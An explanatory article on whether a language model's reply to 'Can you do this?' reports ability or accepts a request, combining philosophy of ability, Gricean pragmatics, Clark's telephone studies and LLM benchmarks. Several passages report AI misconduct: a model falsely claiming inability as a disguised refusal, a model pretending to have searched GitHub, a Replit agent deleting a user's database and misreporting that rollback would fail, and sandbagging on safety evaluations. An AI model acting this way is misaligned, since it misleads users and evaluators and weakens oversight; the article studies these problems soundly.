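# Whether a language model's answer to "Can you do this?" reflects ability or conversational compliance

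## What a question about ability asks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold conversations. Users often start with an *ability question*, which asks whether the model can do a task, such as "Can you translate this?" or "Are you able to draw?" The model answers yes or no, usually fluently and confidently. Researchers also ask such questions, sometimes hoping to learn what a model can do without having to test it. The answer is a *self-report*, which is any statement a model makes about its own abilities or behaviour. The wording of a self-report rarely shows whether it matches what happens when the model attempts the task or is only the reply that suits the conversation.

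*Won't vs. Can't*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gives a good example. Researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 chat model, whether it was able to draw a cat in ASCII art, which is made from keyboard characters. They added that it did not have to draw anything, since they only wanted to know whether it was "physically" able to. The model answered yes and then drew a cat.

That "yes" could be a report of ability, and an attempt would show whether it is true. It could also be the acceptance of a request, like the "sure" of someone who hears "Can you pass the salt?" and reaches for it. The model then drew a cat, which favours this reading, even though the researchers had said that they were not asking for one. Or the model may simply have agreed with a user who seemed to expect a yes. The answer could also express a general belief about AI systems. If the model's training text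 describes chatbots that make ASCII art, it could say yes regardless of its own drawing skill. These differences matter mainly when the conversation stops at "yes" and there is no drawing to check.

A "no" can also reflect either inability or something else. When the researchers asked for a bomb instead of the cat, the same model said it could not draw with ASCII characters at all. This was false, and Anthropic treats it as a refusal worded as inability. The researchers hand-picked their examples, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not behave this way about ASCII art. Sometimes a "no" correctly reports a missing tool. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no internet access, and for some subjects it replied that it could not search GitHub, a site where programmers store code. For other subjects it listed repositories as though it had searched.

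An outdated belief about its abilities can also lead a model to answer "no." One researcher had spent hours watching an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer and browse Wikipedia, then asked a fresh copy to find photos of the researcher on the web. It replied that it could not access the internet. The model then clicked the icon next to Firefox's, which fits Anthropic's interpretation that the reply was another disguised refusal. But many earlier chat models had no internet access, and text about them could lead a newer model to give the same reply. The reply alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

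### What "can" claims

Some of the confusion comes from the word "can", which is unclear even between two people who are both trying to be accurate. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) held that to say something can happen is to say that it is "compossible" with certain facts, meaning that the two could hold together, and that context determines which facts. An ape cannot speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's did not, so in that sense he could speak Finnish. But he had never learnt the language, and he warned readers not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. The answer changes from "can" to "can't" when the speaker counts his lack of training among the relevant facts, even though Lewis himself has not changed. He thought that "able", "capacity" and "power" shift in the same way, so rewording the question with one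 of them does not help.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that the account fails on its own example if "compossible" means logically compatible, because there is no contradiction in a person speaking Finnish without ever having learnt it. The objection seems right on that reading, though a defender of Lewis could add the laws of nature and ordinary facts about how people learn languages to what the speaker holds fixed. Either way, two people may know all the same things about Lewis and still answer "Can he speak Finnish?" differently.

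Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racket and a ball. She has the *specific ability* to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. If she were miles from any court, without equipment, she would keep only the *general ability*. Similarly, a chat model that has lost its connection to a search engine may be good at composing queries and reading results but unable to look anything up.

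Ability of either kind also differs from success on a given occasion. A good golfer who misses an easy putt presumably had the ability to make it. This is a difficulty for the simplest definition in the literature, which says that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried, because the golfer tried and missed. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jaster, is that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high share of the relevant situations in which she intends to act. The speaker still has to specify how high a share is enough and which situations are relevant.

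### What a model can do, and under which conditions

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, extend this work to language models. On their account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output, and an evaluator can check this by altering the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to output 57 for every question would also answer the original question correctly, but it would fail this check.

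Their definition requires reliable success under *some* set of background conditions. Checking a particular "yes" requires a narrower definition, in which *capability* is what the model achieves when it attempts the task with a stated set of tools, number of attempts and grading rule. Changing these conditions may make a true "yes" false.

Tools and other help are the most obvious case. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, writes the dependence as a formula:

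Cap(X; a) = P(success on X | prerequisites set to a)

Here *a* is one of three states: the evaluator leaves the model to work out the task's prerequisites, supplies them correctly, or supplies false ones. For example, a model asked to compare two bars in a chart may fail because it misreads their values, but succeed when given the correct values. The answer to "Can it compare them?" therefore depends on *a*.

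The number of attempts matters as much. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.2, that is 20% for one try and about 89% for ten. The right answer is therefore "probably not" for a user who will read one reply, but "very likely" for a programmer who can run ten candidate solutions and keep whichever passes the tests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by this underlying probability. It sets one threshold below which success is statistically impossible and a higher one above which the model solves the task reliably. Between them, a lucky guess can be mistaken for skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is stricter about single results and defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. A yes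 or no answer requires a cutoff, which the person asking has seldom specified.

"Can" also expresses permission. "You can't park here" is about a rule, and "I can't help with that" often is too. Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a perfect content filter, a separate program that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. They conclude that the model keeps its generic ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability as deployed. Both "it can" and "it can't" are then defensible. A safety evaluator will usually need to know about the generic ability, while a customer encounters only the deployed model's inability.

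### How a chat model comes to answer

How a chat model works explains why its answer need not reflect any of this. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Harding and Sharadin describe the core of the finished model as a function that takes in a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A further procedure converts the scores into probabilities, selects one token and adds it to the list, and the cycle repeats. Because the selection usually involves chance, the same question about ability can get a "yes" one time and a "no" another.

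The developer then trains the model on example conversations and on human preferences. People compare alternative replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Someone rating a reply to "Can you do this?" can see whether it is courteous and sounds helpful, but may have no way to test whether it is true.

Finally, when the model is in use, the developer places a *system prompt* before the user's first message. This text, which the user often never sees, may include instructions for how the model should behave and documentation for the tools it can call. If it describes a search tool, the model can base the answer "yes, I can search" on that description. There is usually no such description for skills like translating a poem or finding a fault in a long program.

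A model can answer "Can you do this?" without consulting a record of its past performance, and it normally has no such record. It also cannot try the task first and check the result. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tests models under this limitation by asking them to predict features of their own responses, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better.

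A model's answer may reflect its ability, because training could leave it with some information about which tasks it tends to get right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that most of the models tested predicted their successes on coding tasks better than chance. Answers from reasoning models are harder to interpret, because these models write out hidden working before they reply and can solve a short task there before saying that they can do it. For this reason, Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero on their single-step tasks.

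### The answer against the performance

With the conditions fixed, there are four ways in which an answer and a performance can combine.

| | The model completes the task when it tries | The model fails when it tries |
|---|---|---|
| **It says yes** | Correct yes | Overclaim |
| **It says no** | Underclaim | Correct no |

An *overclaim* is a yes to a task that the model fails when it tries, and an *underclaim* is a no to a task that it completes. Claude 3 Sonnet underclaimed when it denied that it could make ASCII art. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku overclaimed when it listed GitHub repositories depends on what "search" means. It did if the word means consulting the live site, but this is less clear if it means recalling repositories from training, as Anthropic suggests the model may have understood it. An answer can also be correct by accident. A model that says yes to everything will be right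 about every task it can do, so researchers who measure the agreement between answers and results look at more than the share of correct answers.

A wrong "no" can do users as much harm as a wrong "yes". In July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that, by his account, the agent at first told him a rollback would not work. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The agent's claim was more about the platform than about its own abilities, but a user who believed it would have given up on recovering the data.

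Agents that work through long tasks with little supervision face the same problem before they begin, because a failed attempt uses up time and money and may do damage. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts for coding tasks, each paying one dollar for success and charging one dollar for failure. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected profit is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a contract is worth taking only when *p* is above one half. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. Every model overestimated its chances, including the newest in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances.

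Evaluators may be tempted to ask a model about its abilities instead of testing them, because testing is laborious. Harding and Sharadin point out that no benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) exists for most capabilities of interest. For some, such as designing new pathogens, even building the test may be dangerous. A *probe question*, an ability question that an evaluator asks in order to measure something, takes almost no effort by comparison. The main risk is that the model underclaims. Anthropic warns that a model that recognises a safety evaluation might sandbag (deliberately understate what it can do), and that its developer might then release it without adequate safeguards. An evaluator can discover an underclaim only by getting the model to make a real attempt at the task it said it could not do.

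## Why "Can you…?" is often heard as a request

An evaluator's question about ability can have the same wording as a user's request for help. Grammatically, "Can you translate this?" is a question about ability, but a person who hears it with a letter in front of them will usually start translating. Philosophers use the term *speech act* for what a speaker does in saying something, such as asking, requesting or promising. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives "Open the window" as an example of a direct request. An *indirect request* takes another form, as when someone who wants the salt asks "Can you pass the salt?" How hearers get from the question to the request affects what their replies mean.

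### From a question to a request

Most accounts start from the philosopher Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Grice held that people in conversation normally follow a *cooperative principle*, each contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims. Quantity requires speakers to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Quality requires them not to say what they believe to be false or have no evidence for. Relation requires them to be relevant, and Manner requires them to be clear, brief and orderly.

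Hearers rely on Grice's maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond her words. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open. Grice called this an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer infers. The speaker can also cancel an implicature, so the passer-by could add "but it may be closed by now" without contradicting himself.

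John Searle, in "Indirect Speech Acts" (1975), combined Grice's idea with his own theory of what each kind of speech act requires. The lecture notes *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025) list his four conditions on a request. The hearer is able to do the act (the preparatory condition), the speaker wants the hearer to do it (sincerity), the speaker's words concern a future act of the hearer (propositional content), and the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it (the essential condition). "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the first of these. Searle set out ten steps that would take a hearer from there to a request. In simpler words, the hearer reasons as follows:

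1. She has asked me whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. I assume that she is cooperating, so her question has some point.
3. Nothing here suggests that she has a theoretical interest in my ability to pass salt.
4. She probably knows already that the answer is yes.
5. So this is probably not just a question, and she has some further aim.
6. One condition on requesting anything is that the hearer can do it.
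7. So a "yes" to her question would mean that this condition holds for a request to pass the salt.
8. We are at dinner, where people use salt and pass it to each other.
9. So she has alluded to a condition on a request that she quite likely wants me to carry out.
10. Since I can see no other plausible aim, she is probably requesting the salt.

Searle did not think that people go through these steps consciously. The list is useful because it shows which facts the hearer depends on, and so which facts would have to change for the question to be only a question. When a new acquaintance asks "Can you pole-vault?", the reasoning fails at step three, because she may well be curious, and again at step four, because she does not know the answer. A request would also make little sense without a pole nearby. But if a coach whose only vaulter has just been injured asks another athlete the same question,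 it is probably a request to compete. Conversely, a doctor examining an injured arm could ask "Can you pass the salt?" only to find out whether the patient is able to.

Searle noted that step four helps the inference but is not essential to it. A speaker may want something done without knowing whether the hearer can do it, as many people do when they ask a chat model for help.

"Are you able to pass the salt?" asks about the same condition as "Can you pass the salt?", so Searle's ten-step derivation should lead from it to a request just as easily. But English speakers find it a less natural way to ask for salt. The psychologist Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, notes that "please" fits at many points in the idiomatic forms and at few or none in the others. Searle responded by adding a maxim that people should speak idiomatically unless they have a special reason not to.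 The maxim does not explain what makes one form idiomatic and the other not, and the rival accounts disagree mainly about that.

### Rules, habits and meanings

The linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff proposed "conversational postulates", rules that link the literal question directly to the request. As Perrault and Allen summarise them in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), a sincere request requires that the speaker wants the act done, and that the hearer can do it, is willing to do it and would not do it unprompted. A speaker can therefore convey a request by saying that she wants the act done ("I want you to pass the salt") or by asking about one of the conditions on the hearer ("Can you pass the salt?").

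"Can you pass the salt?" fits this rule, but so does "Can you pole-vault?" Gordon and Lakoff limited the rule to cases where the hearer assumes that the speaker does not mean the literal question. Only that restriction separates the two sentences, and it leaves out speakers who mean both the question and the request. Perrault and Allen also object that the postulates do not cover "Is the salt near you?" or "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt", and do not explain why "Do I want the salt?" cannot be a request.

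Morgan (1978), in *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, distinguished conventions of language, which give a sentence its literal meaning, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use a sentence with that meaning to do. On his view, "Can you pass the salt?" keeps its literal meaning, but the implicature has become attached to the expression through use, so the hearer doesn't need to work it out. This explains why "Are you able to…?" is a weaker request, since it has much the same meaning but a different history of use. It explains less about pole-vaulting, because the hearer still has to judge whether the speaker might want something done. Simons and Zollman (2019), in *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, apply a notion of "natural convention" to English indirect requests. They base it on David Lewis's account of convention, in which people follow a regularity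 because others do, although a different one could have served them as well.

Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone go further in *Imagination and Convention* (2015), arguing that the rules of English give "Can you pass the salt?" a request reading. A competent speaker knows this reading much as she knows that "bank" has two meanings, and the hearer has to choose the right one. The use of "please" in "Can you please pass the salt?" supports their view, since it suggests that the request is part of the sentence's grammar. However, "Can you pole-vault?" has the same grammar, so it should have a request reading too. To reject that reading, the hearer needs the same facts about poles and coaches that Searle's derivation uses.

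A related proposal comes from construction grammar, which treats a language as a large stock of learned pairings of form and function. Anatol Stefanowitsch argued in 2003 that conventional indirect requests are idiomatic constructions. English would then have two "Can you X?" constructions, one for questions about ability and one for requests. "Pass the salt" fits the request construction because it names a single action that the hearer could do now, while "pole-vault", with no occasion specified, names a skill and fits the ability question. This is the neatest treatment of the pair, and it also distinguishes "Can you translate Finnish?" from "Can you translate this?" The coach example is still a problem for it, because the situation turns the skill question into a request even though the wording is the same.

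Experiments suggest that hearers don't always work through something like the ten steps to understand these sentences. Clark reports an experiment by Schweller in which people understood sentences in a conventional request form faster when the context made them requests than when it made them literal questions. For sentences without such a form, the literal reading was faster. Shapiro and Murphy (1993), in *Can you answer a question for me?*, took their two experiments as evidence that people derive a single plausible interpretation for each sentence, direct or indirect. Neither result distinguishes between Morgan's account, Lepore and Stone's account, and the two-constructions account, since all three let the hearer skip the long inference.

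None of them can do without inference entirely, though. "Is the salt near you?" is not a standard formula for requests, but it can still get the speaker the salt. The computer scientists Hinkelman and Allen therefore combine both kinds of information. In their method, features such as the verb form and adverbs suggest a range of readings, and reasoning about the speaker's plans removes the inappropriate ones. The method treats "Can you pass the salt?" as a typical indirect request but not "Are you able to pass the salt?" Some such mixture seems the most plausible account, because a listener needs the situation to interpret the pole-vault question, while the difference between "can" and "are you able" depends partly on the wording.

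### Recognising the speaker's plan

Perrault and Allen had earlier worked out how a hearer could reason about a speaker's plans. They describe each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must hold before someone can do it properly. A speaker plans actions whose effects will achieve her goal, and the hearer works backwards from the actions to the goal. For example, if the speaker seems to want to do an action, the hearer can infer that she plausibly wants its effects. In one of their examples, a customer asks a store clerk "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them for him, even though he may have intended to fetch them himself.

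Their algorithm gives two routes from "Can you tell me the secret?" to telling it. Both begin when the hearer recognises a yes/no question. On the first route, the hearer assumes that the speaker only wants to know whether the hearer could tell the secret, then infers that the speaker would like to know the secret itself, and helpfully tells her. On the second, the hearer recognises that the speaker *intends* all this, including the telling. Only on the second route has the speaker made a request. The hearer tells the secret either way, so an observer would see no difference.

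Such a question can also be purely literal. A parent leaving a child at a station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes or no. None of the inference rules guarantees its conclusion, and several may apply at once, so the algorithm rates the outcomes for plausibility. Perrault and Allen tested it in a program that acted as an information clerk at a railway station, where patrons have only a few likely goals. To interpret "Can you pole-vault?", such a method would have to find a goal that the answer serves. The coach has an obvious one, but the acquaintance may only want to know.

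### What merchants said on the telephone

Clark tested how people respond when a question could also be a request. A woman telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area, asked each one question, and wrote down the reply word for word. A merchant who heard "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" could answer the literal question ("Yes, I could"), give the information ("Six"), or do both. The first three questions in the table each went to 30 small shops, and the last three each went to 50 bank clerks. The remaining replies fit none of the columns.

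| What the caller asked | Literal answer only | Literal answer and information | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| Can you please tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account? | 0% | 8% | 92% |
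| Can you tell me what the interest is…? | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Are you able to tell me what the interest is…? | 4% | 30% | 64% |

Every clerk who heard "Can you tell me…?" gave the interest rate, and most did so without first saying "yes". "Are you able to tell me…?" asks about the same ability. About twice as many clerks answered it literally, but only two of the 50 did so without also giving the rate.

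Clark explained the pattern with two probabilities. Let *q* be the hearer's estimate that the speaker means the literal question seriously, and *r* the estimate that she means the request. The hearer answers the question with probability *q*. If he has answered it, he goes on to respond to the request with probability *r*. If he has not, he responds to the request for certain, because he has to say something. The three kinds of reply then have these probabilities:

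- literal answer only: *q*(1 − *r*)
- both: *qr*
- information only: 1 − *q*

The replies allow an estimate of each value. For "Do you close before seven tonight?", replies with a literal answer make up 70 of the 97 percentage points in the table, so *q* is about 0.72. Replies that also give the closing time make up 57 of those 70 points, so *r* is about 0.81. For the savings account, *q* was 0.16 with "Can you" and 0.35 with "Are you able". Clark's estimates under two other decision rules showed much the same pattern.

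The caller's apparent goal mattered too. She asked 100 liquor merchants whether a fifth (a bottle) of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than five dollars. *q* was 0.50 when she began by saying she wanted to buy some bourbon, but 0.67 when she began by saying she had five dollars to spend, since a yes or no was then useful to her.

The effect was much larger with restaurants. Among those that could say yes to "Do you accept Master Charge cards?", 94% said only yes. When the question was "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?", 10% said only yes and 89% said which cards they took. Clark's explanation is that a caller who names one card probably owns that card, while a caller who asks about "any kinds" probably owns several and needs to know which ones the restaurant takes.

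These figures come from brief calls to strangers in 1970s California, and people's answering habits differ even between nearby settings. When Munro asked 61 students on the UCLA campus whether they could tell him the time, 31 gave both a literal answer and the time. Clark attributed this to greater politeness between students who were face to face. The caller also always asked for information, so merchants could show they were able to comply simply by giving it.

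### When the speaker is unsure of the hearer's ability

A speaker can mean the question and the request equally seriously. Clark illustrates this with "Can you tell me the square root of ten?" If the hearer has been reading numbers from an open table of square roots, the question is a formality and "3.16" is a complete reply. If he is in an armchair with a newspaper, the speaker may not know whether he can tell her. She is then making what Clark calls a conditional request, asking him for the number if he is able to give it. A cooperative hearer might reply "Yes, it's 3.16".

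Clark also expected merchants to take the literal question more seriously when their ability to answer was less obvious, but his evidence for this is weaker than his evidence on wording. He compared requests for the closing time with requests for the price of a bottle of whiskey. The estimate of *q* rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, a marginally significant difference. Many merchants also had to leave the telephone to check the price, and some may have said "yes" just to show that they had heard.

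In *How to Make Requests That Overcome Obstacles to Compliance*, Francik and Clark (1985) hypothesized that speakers design a request around whatever is most likely to prevent the hearer from complying. Linglib, an online software library of linguistic research, documents their three experiments. In the first, 30 people each made requests in 24 scenarios, where the obstacle was either high or low. In one scenario, they asked a student for the time, and the student was either wearing a watch or clearly not wearing one. When the obstacle was high, people made fewer direct requests, and their wording matched the obstacle. They used "Do you know…?" when the hearer might not know and "Do you remember…?" when the hearer might have forgotten. Someone who asks "Did you happen to see what time the concert begins?" in effect says "if you saw it, tell me".

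In the second experiment, ten people ranked the requests from most to least direct. They ranked requests with high obstacles as modestly less direct, with an average rank of 4.09 compared with 3.64 for low obstacles (1 is the most direct). In the third, 18 people rated how appropriate five request forms were on a scale from 1 to 7. "Do you know…?" averaged 5.19 where ability was the problem but only 2.63 where willingness was. "Can you…?" and "Could you…?" scored well in every kind of scenario because they can cover both ability and willingness. They scored less well when the obstacle was high and could be named with a more specific form.

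The flexibility of "can" is convenient for speakers but makes the reply harder to interpret. A hearer cannot tell from "Can you help me move on Saturday?" whether the speaker doubts his strength, free time or willingness, or has no doubts. A user who uploads a blurred photograph and asks a chat model "Can you read this?" may be unsure whether it can, but will want the text if it can. The user is then both asking about ability and making a request.

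### What "yes" and "I can't" convey

Clark proposed that a cooperative reply always addresses what the speaker ultimately meant, which here is the request. Giving the time in reply to "Can you tell me what time it is?" also answers the literal question, because it shows that the hearer can tell the time. A hearer who says only "Yes, I can" answers the question without fulfilling the request, either because he took the words as a mere question or because he is being deliberately unhelpful. When the task will take a while, however, it is natural to say "yes" at the start, and this may only mean that the hearer has agreed to begin.

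In the whiskey calls, fifteen merchants said "yes" or "sure" when the caller asked whether they could tell her the price. Ten of them then left the telephone to look it up, so they had accepted the request before they had the price. Clark quotes replies such as "Sure, just a moment."

"Would you mind…?" gives even clearer evidence, since someone happy to help would answer "no" if they took the question literally. Of the seven merchants who answered that part of the closing-time question, six said "yes", "yeah" or "uh huh" and then gave the time. When students asked 135 others on the Stanford campus "Would you mind telling me the time?", they got 37 affirmative answers and 26 negative ones. Clark's preferred explanation is that people who said "yes" were answering an implied "Will you tell me?", not saying that they minded.

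The choice of word gives a small clue to whether someone is answering a real question or responding to a request. In the liquor calls, 70% of the affirmative answers to a real question, whether a bottle cost more than five or six dollars, used the word "yes". Only 20 to 25% of the affirmative answers to the conventional requests did, because people preferred "yeah" and "sure". Clark had not predicted this difference, and the comparison rests on fewer than a hundred replies.

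A bare "yes" can also mislead when it is true. When callers asked restaurateurs whether they accepted credit cards, all of those who accepted only one kind named it, while only 60% of those who accepted all five named them. Clark gives the Gricean explanation that "yes" alone would suggest the restaurant took any major card. By the same reasoning, someone who can translate a Finnish menu but not a Finnish contract should not answer only "yes" to "Can you translate Finnish?"

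Refusals are harder to interpret. Clark observes that "Can you loan me $100?" is more polite than "Loan me $100" because it gives the hearer options, or at least appears to. A hearer who does not want to lend the money can reply "Sorry, I can't" and add that he is short of cash. This presents the refusal as a matter of ability, so he does not have to say he is unwilling. The excuse works because it could be true, so the person asking usually cannot tell whether it is.

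Other people refuse by citing a rule. One liquor dealer told Clark's caller, "No, we don't give our prices out on the phone." He was presumably able to tell her the price, and his "no" meant that he was unwilling or not allowed to. Such refusals were too rare in the early experiments for Clark to analyse, so his data do not show how often people say they can't when they mean they won't.

Some indirect evidence suggests that unwillingness is a more delicate subject than inability. In Francik and Clark's first experiment, speakers sometimes avoided the obstacle by asking for related information that the hearer would be willing to give. They did this in 23% of requests where unwillingness was a serious obstacle and 9% where it was a slight one. When the obstacle was permission, the figures were 37% and 17%. They never did it when the obstacle was ability. Paulson and Roloff (1997), in *The Effect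 of Request Form and Content on Constructing Obstacles to Compliance*, found that people saw requests that name an obstacle as more polite, especially when the obstacle was unwillingness, and that such requests tended to receive more polite refusals. If people can mention inability openly but have to be careful about unwillingness, "I can't" is an easy way to decline. Chat models learn from text in which people decline this way, and they sometimes phrase refusals the same way.

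### Cancelling the request

A speaker who wants only the answer can say, "Can you pass the salt? You don't need to do it. I only want to know." The addition is unusual at dinner, but it does not contradict the question. Step three of Searle's derivation rules out a theoretical interest in the hearer's ability. The addition shows that the speaker does have that interest, so the hearer does not go on to infer a request. On Morgan's account, the speaker sets aside a habit of use and keeps the literal meaning.

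Cancellation cannot show which account is right, although Grice treated it as a mark of implicature. Lepore and Stone can say that the cancelling words tell the hearer which of two meanings to choose, just as "I mean the river bank" does for "bank". Someone who thinks there are two constructions can say something similar.

The request reading is harder to cancel in some wordings than in others. "Can you please pass the salt? I only want to know" sounds wrong because "please" has already marked the sentence as a request. Replacing "can" with "are you able" helps, but 94% of the clerks who heard "Are you able to tell me…?" still told the caller the interest rate. An evaluator who makes only this change should expect many hearers to still treat the question as a request.

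Even when a speaker explicitly says that a question is not a request, the hearer may still help by Perrault and Allen's first route, without thinking that the speaker has requested anything. A guest may say "Can that window open? I'm only asking", and a considerate host may open it anyway. Claude 3 Sonnet may likewise have drawn its ASCII cat as an unrequested extra, so the drawing alone did not show that the model had mistaken the question for a request.

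A speaker can also remove the opportunity to comply, for example by asking "Can you translate Finnish?" without supplying any Finnish. The hearer then has nothing to translate, so his "yes" can't be the start of a translation. But people often ask such questions to prepare for a request, as when a friend asks "Can you drive?" the day before a long trip. A hearer who expects the request and doesn't want to make the trip already has a reason to say no.

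## How language models take "Can you…?"

People usually respond to "Can you…?" by doing what the speaker wants, and chat models often do too. Saying that a model "takes" the question as a request can mean only that its reply would suit a request, which an observer can judge from the text. It need not imply anything about the model's inner workings. "Can you write a sonnet?" is a convenient example because a model can comply at once, without needing a document or a tool.

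### Five kinds of reply

| Reply | Reading it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I can." | A question about ability | Whether the "yes" is true, and whether it also accepts a request |
| "Yes", then a sonnet | Both a question and a request | Whether the "yes" is an answer or only a polite opening |
| A sonnet | A request | Whether the poem is an unrequested extra |
| "What should it be about?" | A request that lacks a detail | Whether the model can write a sonnet |
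| "No, but I can suggest some rhymes." | A request that the model declines | Whether the cause is inability, a rule or an outdated belief |

Only the two replies that contain a sonnet are direct evidence of capability, because a reader can check the lines, metre and rhymes. "Yes, I can" gives the reader nothing to check, though it looks like the plainest self-report. "What should it be about?" implies that the model can write a sonnet, but a model could ask for a subject and then write a poem that isn't one.

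Clark counted his merchants' "yes" as an answer to the literal question. It is riskier to do the same when a chat model says "yes" before the poem. *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond*, a paper on dialogue systems, cites studies in which people found "Yes. Here you go" more polite than "here you go" alone. If human raters share this preference, training could reward the "yes" for its politeness, and the model would then say it before almost any task.

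An assistant can also say it is able to do a task but decline to do it. In IEEE Spectrum's *How not to order water from a robot waiter*, a reporter asked a digital assistant "Can you count to 10?" and it counted. When the reporter changed the number to 1000, it replied in effect that it could, but that this would take a very long time and a smaller number would be better. Whether the assistant counted or only said it could seems to have depended on the size of the task.

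No study appears to have counted how often chat models give each kind of reply to ability questions. Such a count would have to include many tasks and repeat each question, because the same model can reply differently each time. Researchers have instead mostly tested whether models can infer a speaker's indirect meaning.

### Tests of indirect meaning

In 2022, Ruis and colleagues began an early study of this kind, which tested whether widely used models could tell if an indirect answer meant yes or no. In an example from the abstract of the study's first version, someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", which people understand as "no".

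The paper was later retitled to say that "fine-tuning strategy matters" for this task. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. *Instruction tuning*, a common form, uses instructions paired with suitable responses. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it concerns indirect answers, not indirect requests.

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared direct and indirect uses of the same sentence. The researchers wrote 240 short scenarios in 120 pairs. In one scenario, a husband says "It's nice outside" when his wife asks about the weather. In its partner, a wife says it to her husband, who has been lying on the couch, to suggest that they go out. Models had to choose the speaker's purpose from four options, one of which was the purpose in the paired scenario.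 The researchers ran each of 12 models three times and gave the same test to 52 South Koreans.

People scored 78%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 72% and GPT-4 at 71%. Eleven of the 12 models did worse on indirect uses than on direct ones, by 32 percentage points on average. GPT-4 scored 85% on direct uses and 58% on indirect ones. Claude 3 Opus was the exception, scoring 69% on direct uses and 75% on indirect ones. People also tended to do better on indirect uses. The hardest indirect uses were those meant to get the hearer to do something. People identified 72% of these, Claude 3 Opus 63% and GPT-3.5 19%.

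These results probably understate how well current models handle "Can you…?" The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and every test sentence was a statement rather than a conventionally worded request. Some entries in the answer key are also debatable. In one scenario, a restaurant employee tells people waiting outside that "It's sold out". The researchers counted this as a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took it as information, so the key may be wrong. Requests with a more obvious purpose were easier to recognise. When a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the people and ten of the models recognised a request.

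*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept the wording of each question fixed and varied the context. "Don't you feel cold?" may be a simple enquiry, but if a timid house guest says it to a host beside an open, drafty window, it probably means "Please close the window". Arai and Ren started with 300 everyday questions and had GPT-4o write contexts that gave each one different meanings. Human annotators then chose among five meanings for each case, and the 819 cases where at least four of five annotators agreed were kept.

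The researchers tested 12 models on 400 of the harder cases. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, while GPT-5 scored 62% and the small GPT-5 Nano 45%. The human average was 88%, and guessing would give 20%. The paper's introduction reports 76% for GPT-4o, but its detailed results report 62%. The researchers chose these cases partly because annotators and models had agreed less on them, so the gap between humans and models is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

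The models' errors often came from reading too much into a situation. A parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music then asked, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this to mean "Please lower the volume", but one model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music." The question was a standard request with "please" in it, so a model can miss a request even when the wording is familiar. However, the test asked for the implied meaning, and the same model might well have turned the music down if given the controls.

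On the full set of cases, instructions that guided the model's reasoning or warned against over-reading helped the smaller models, raising GPT-5 Nano's score from 41% to 73%. They had little or no effect on larger models. GPT-5 Nano could evidently make many of these inferences but did not do so without the instructions.

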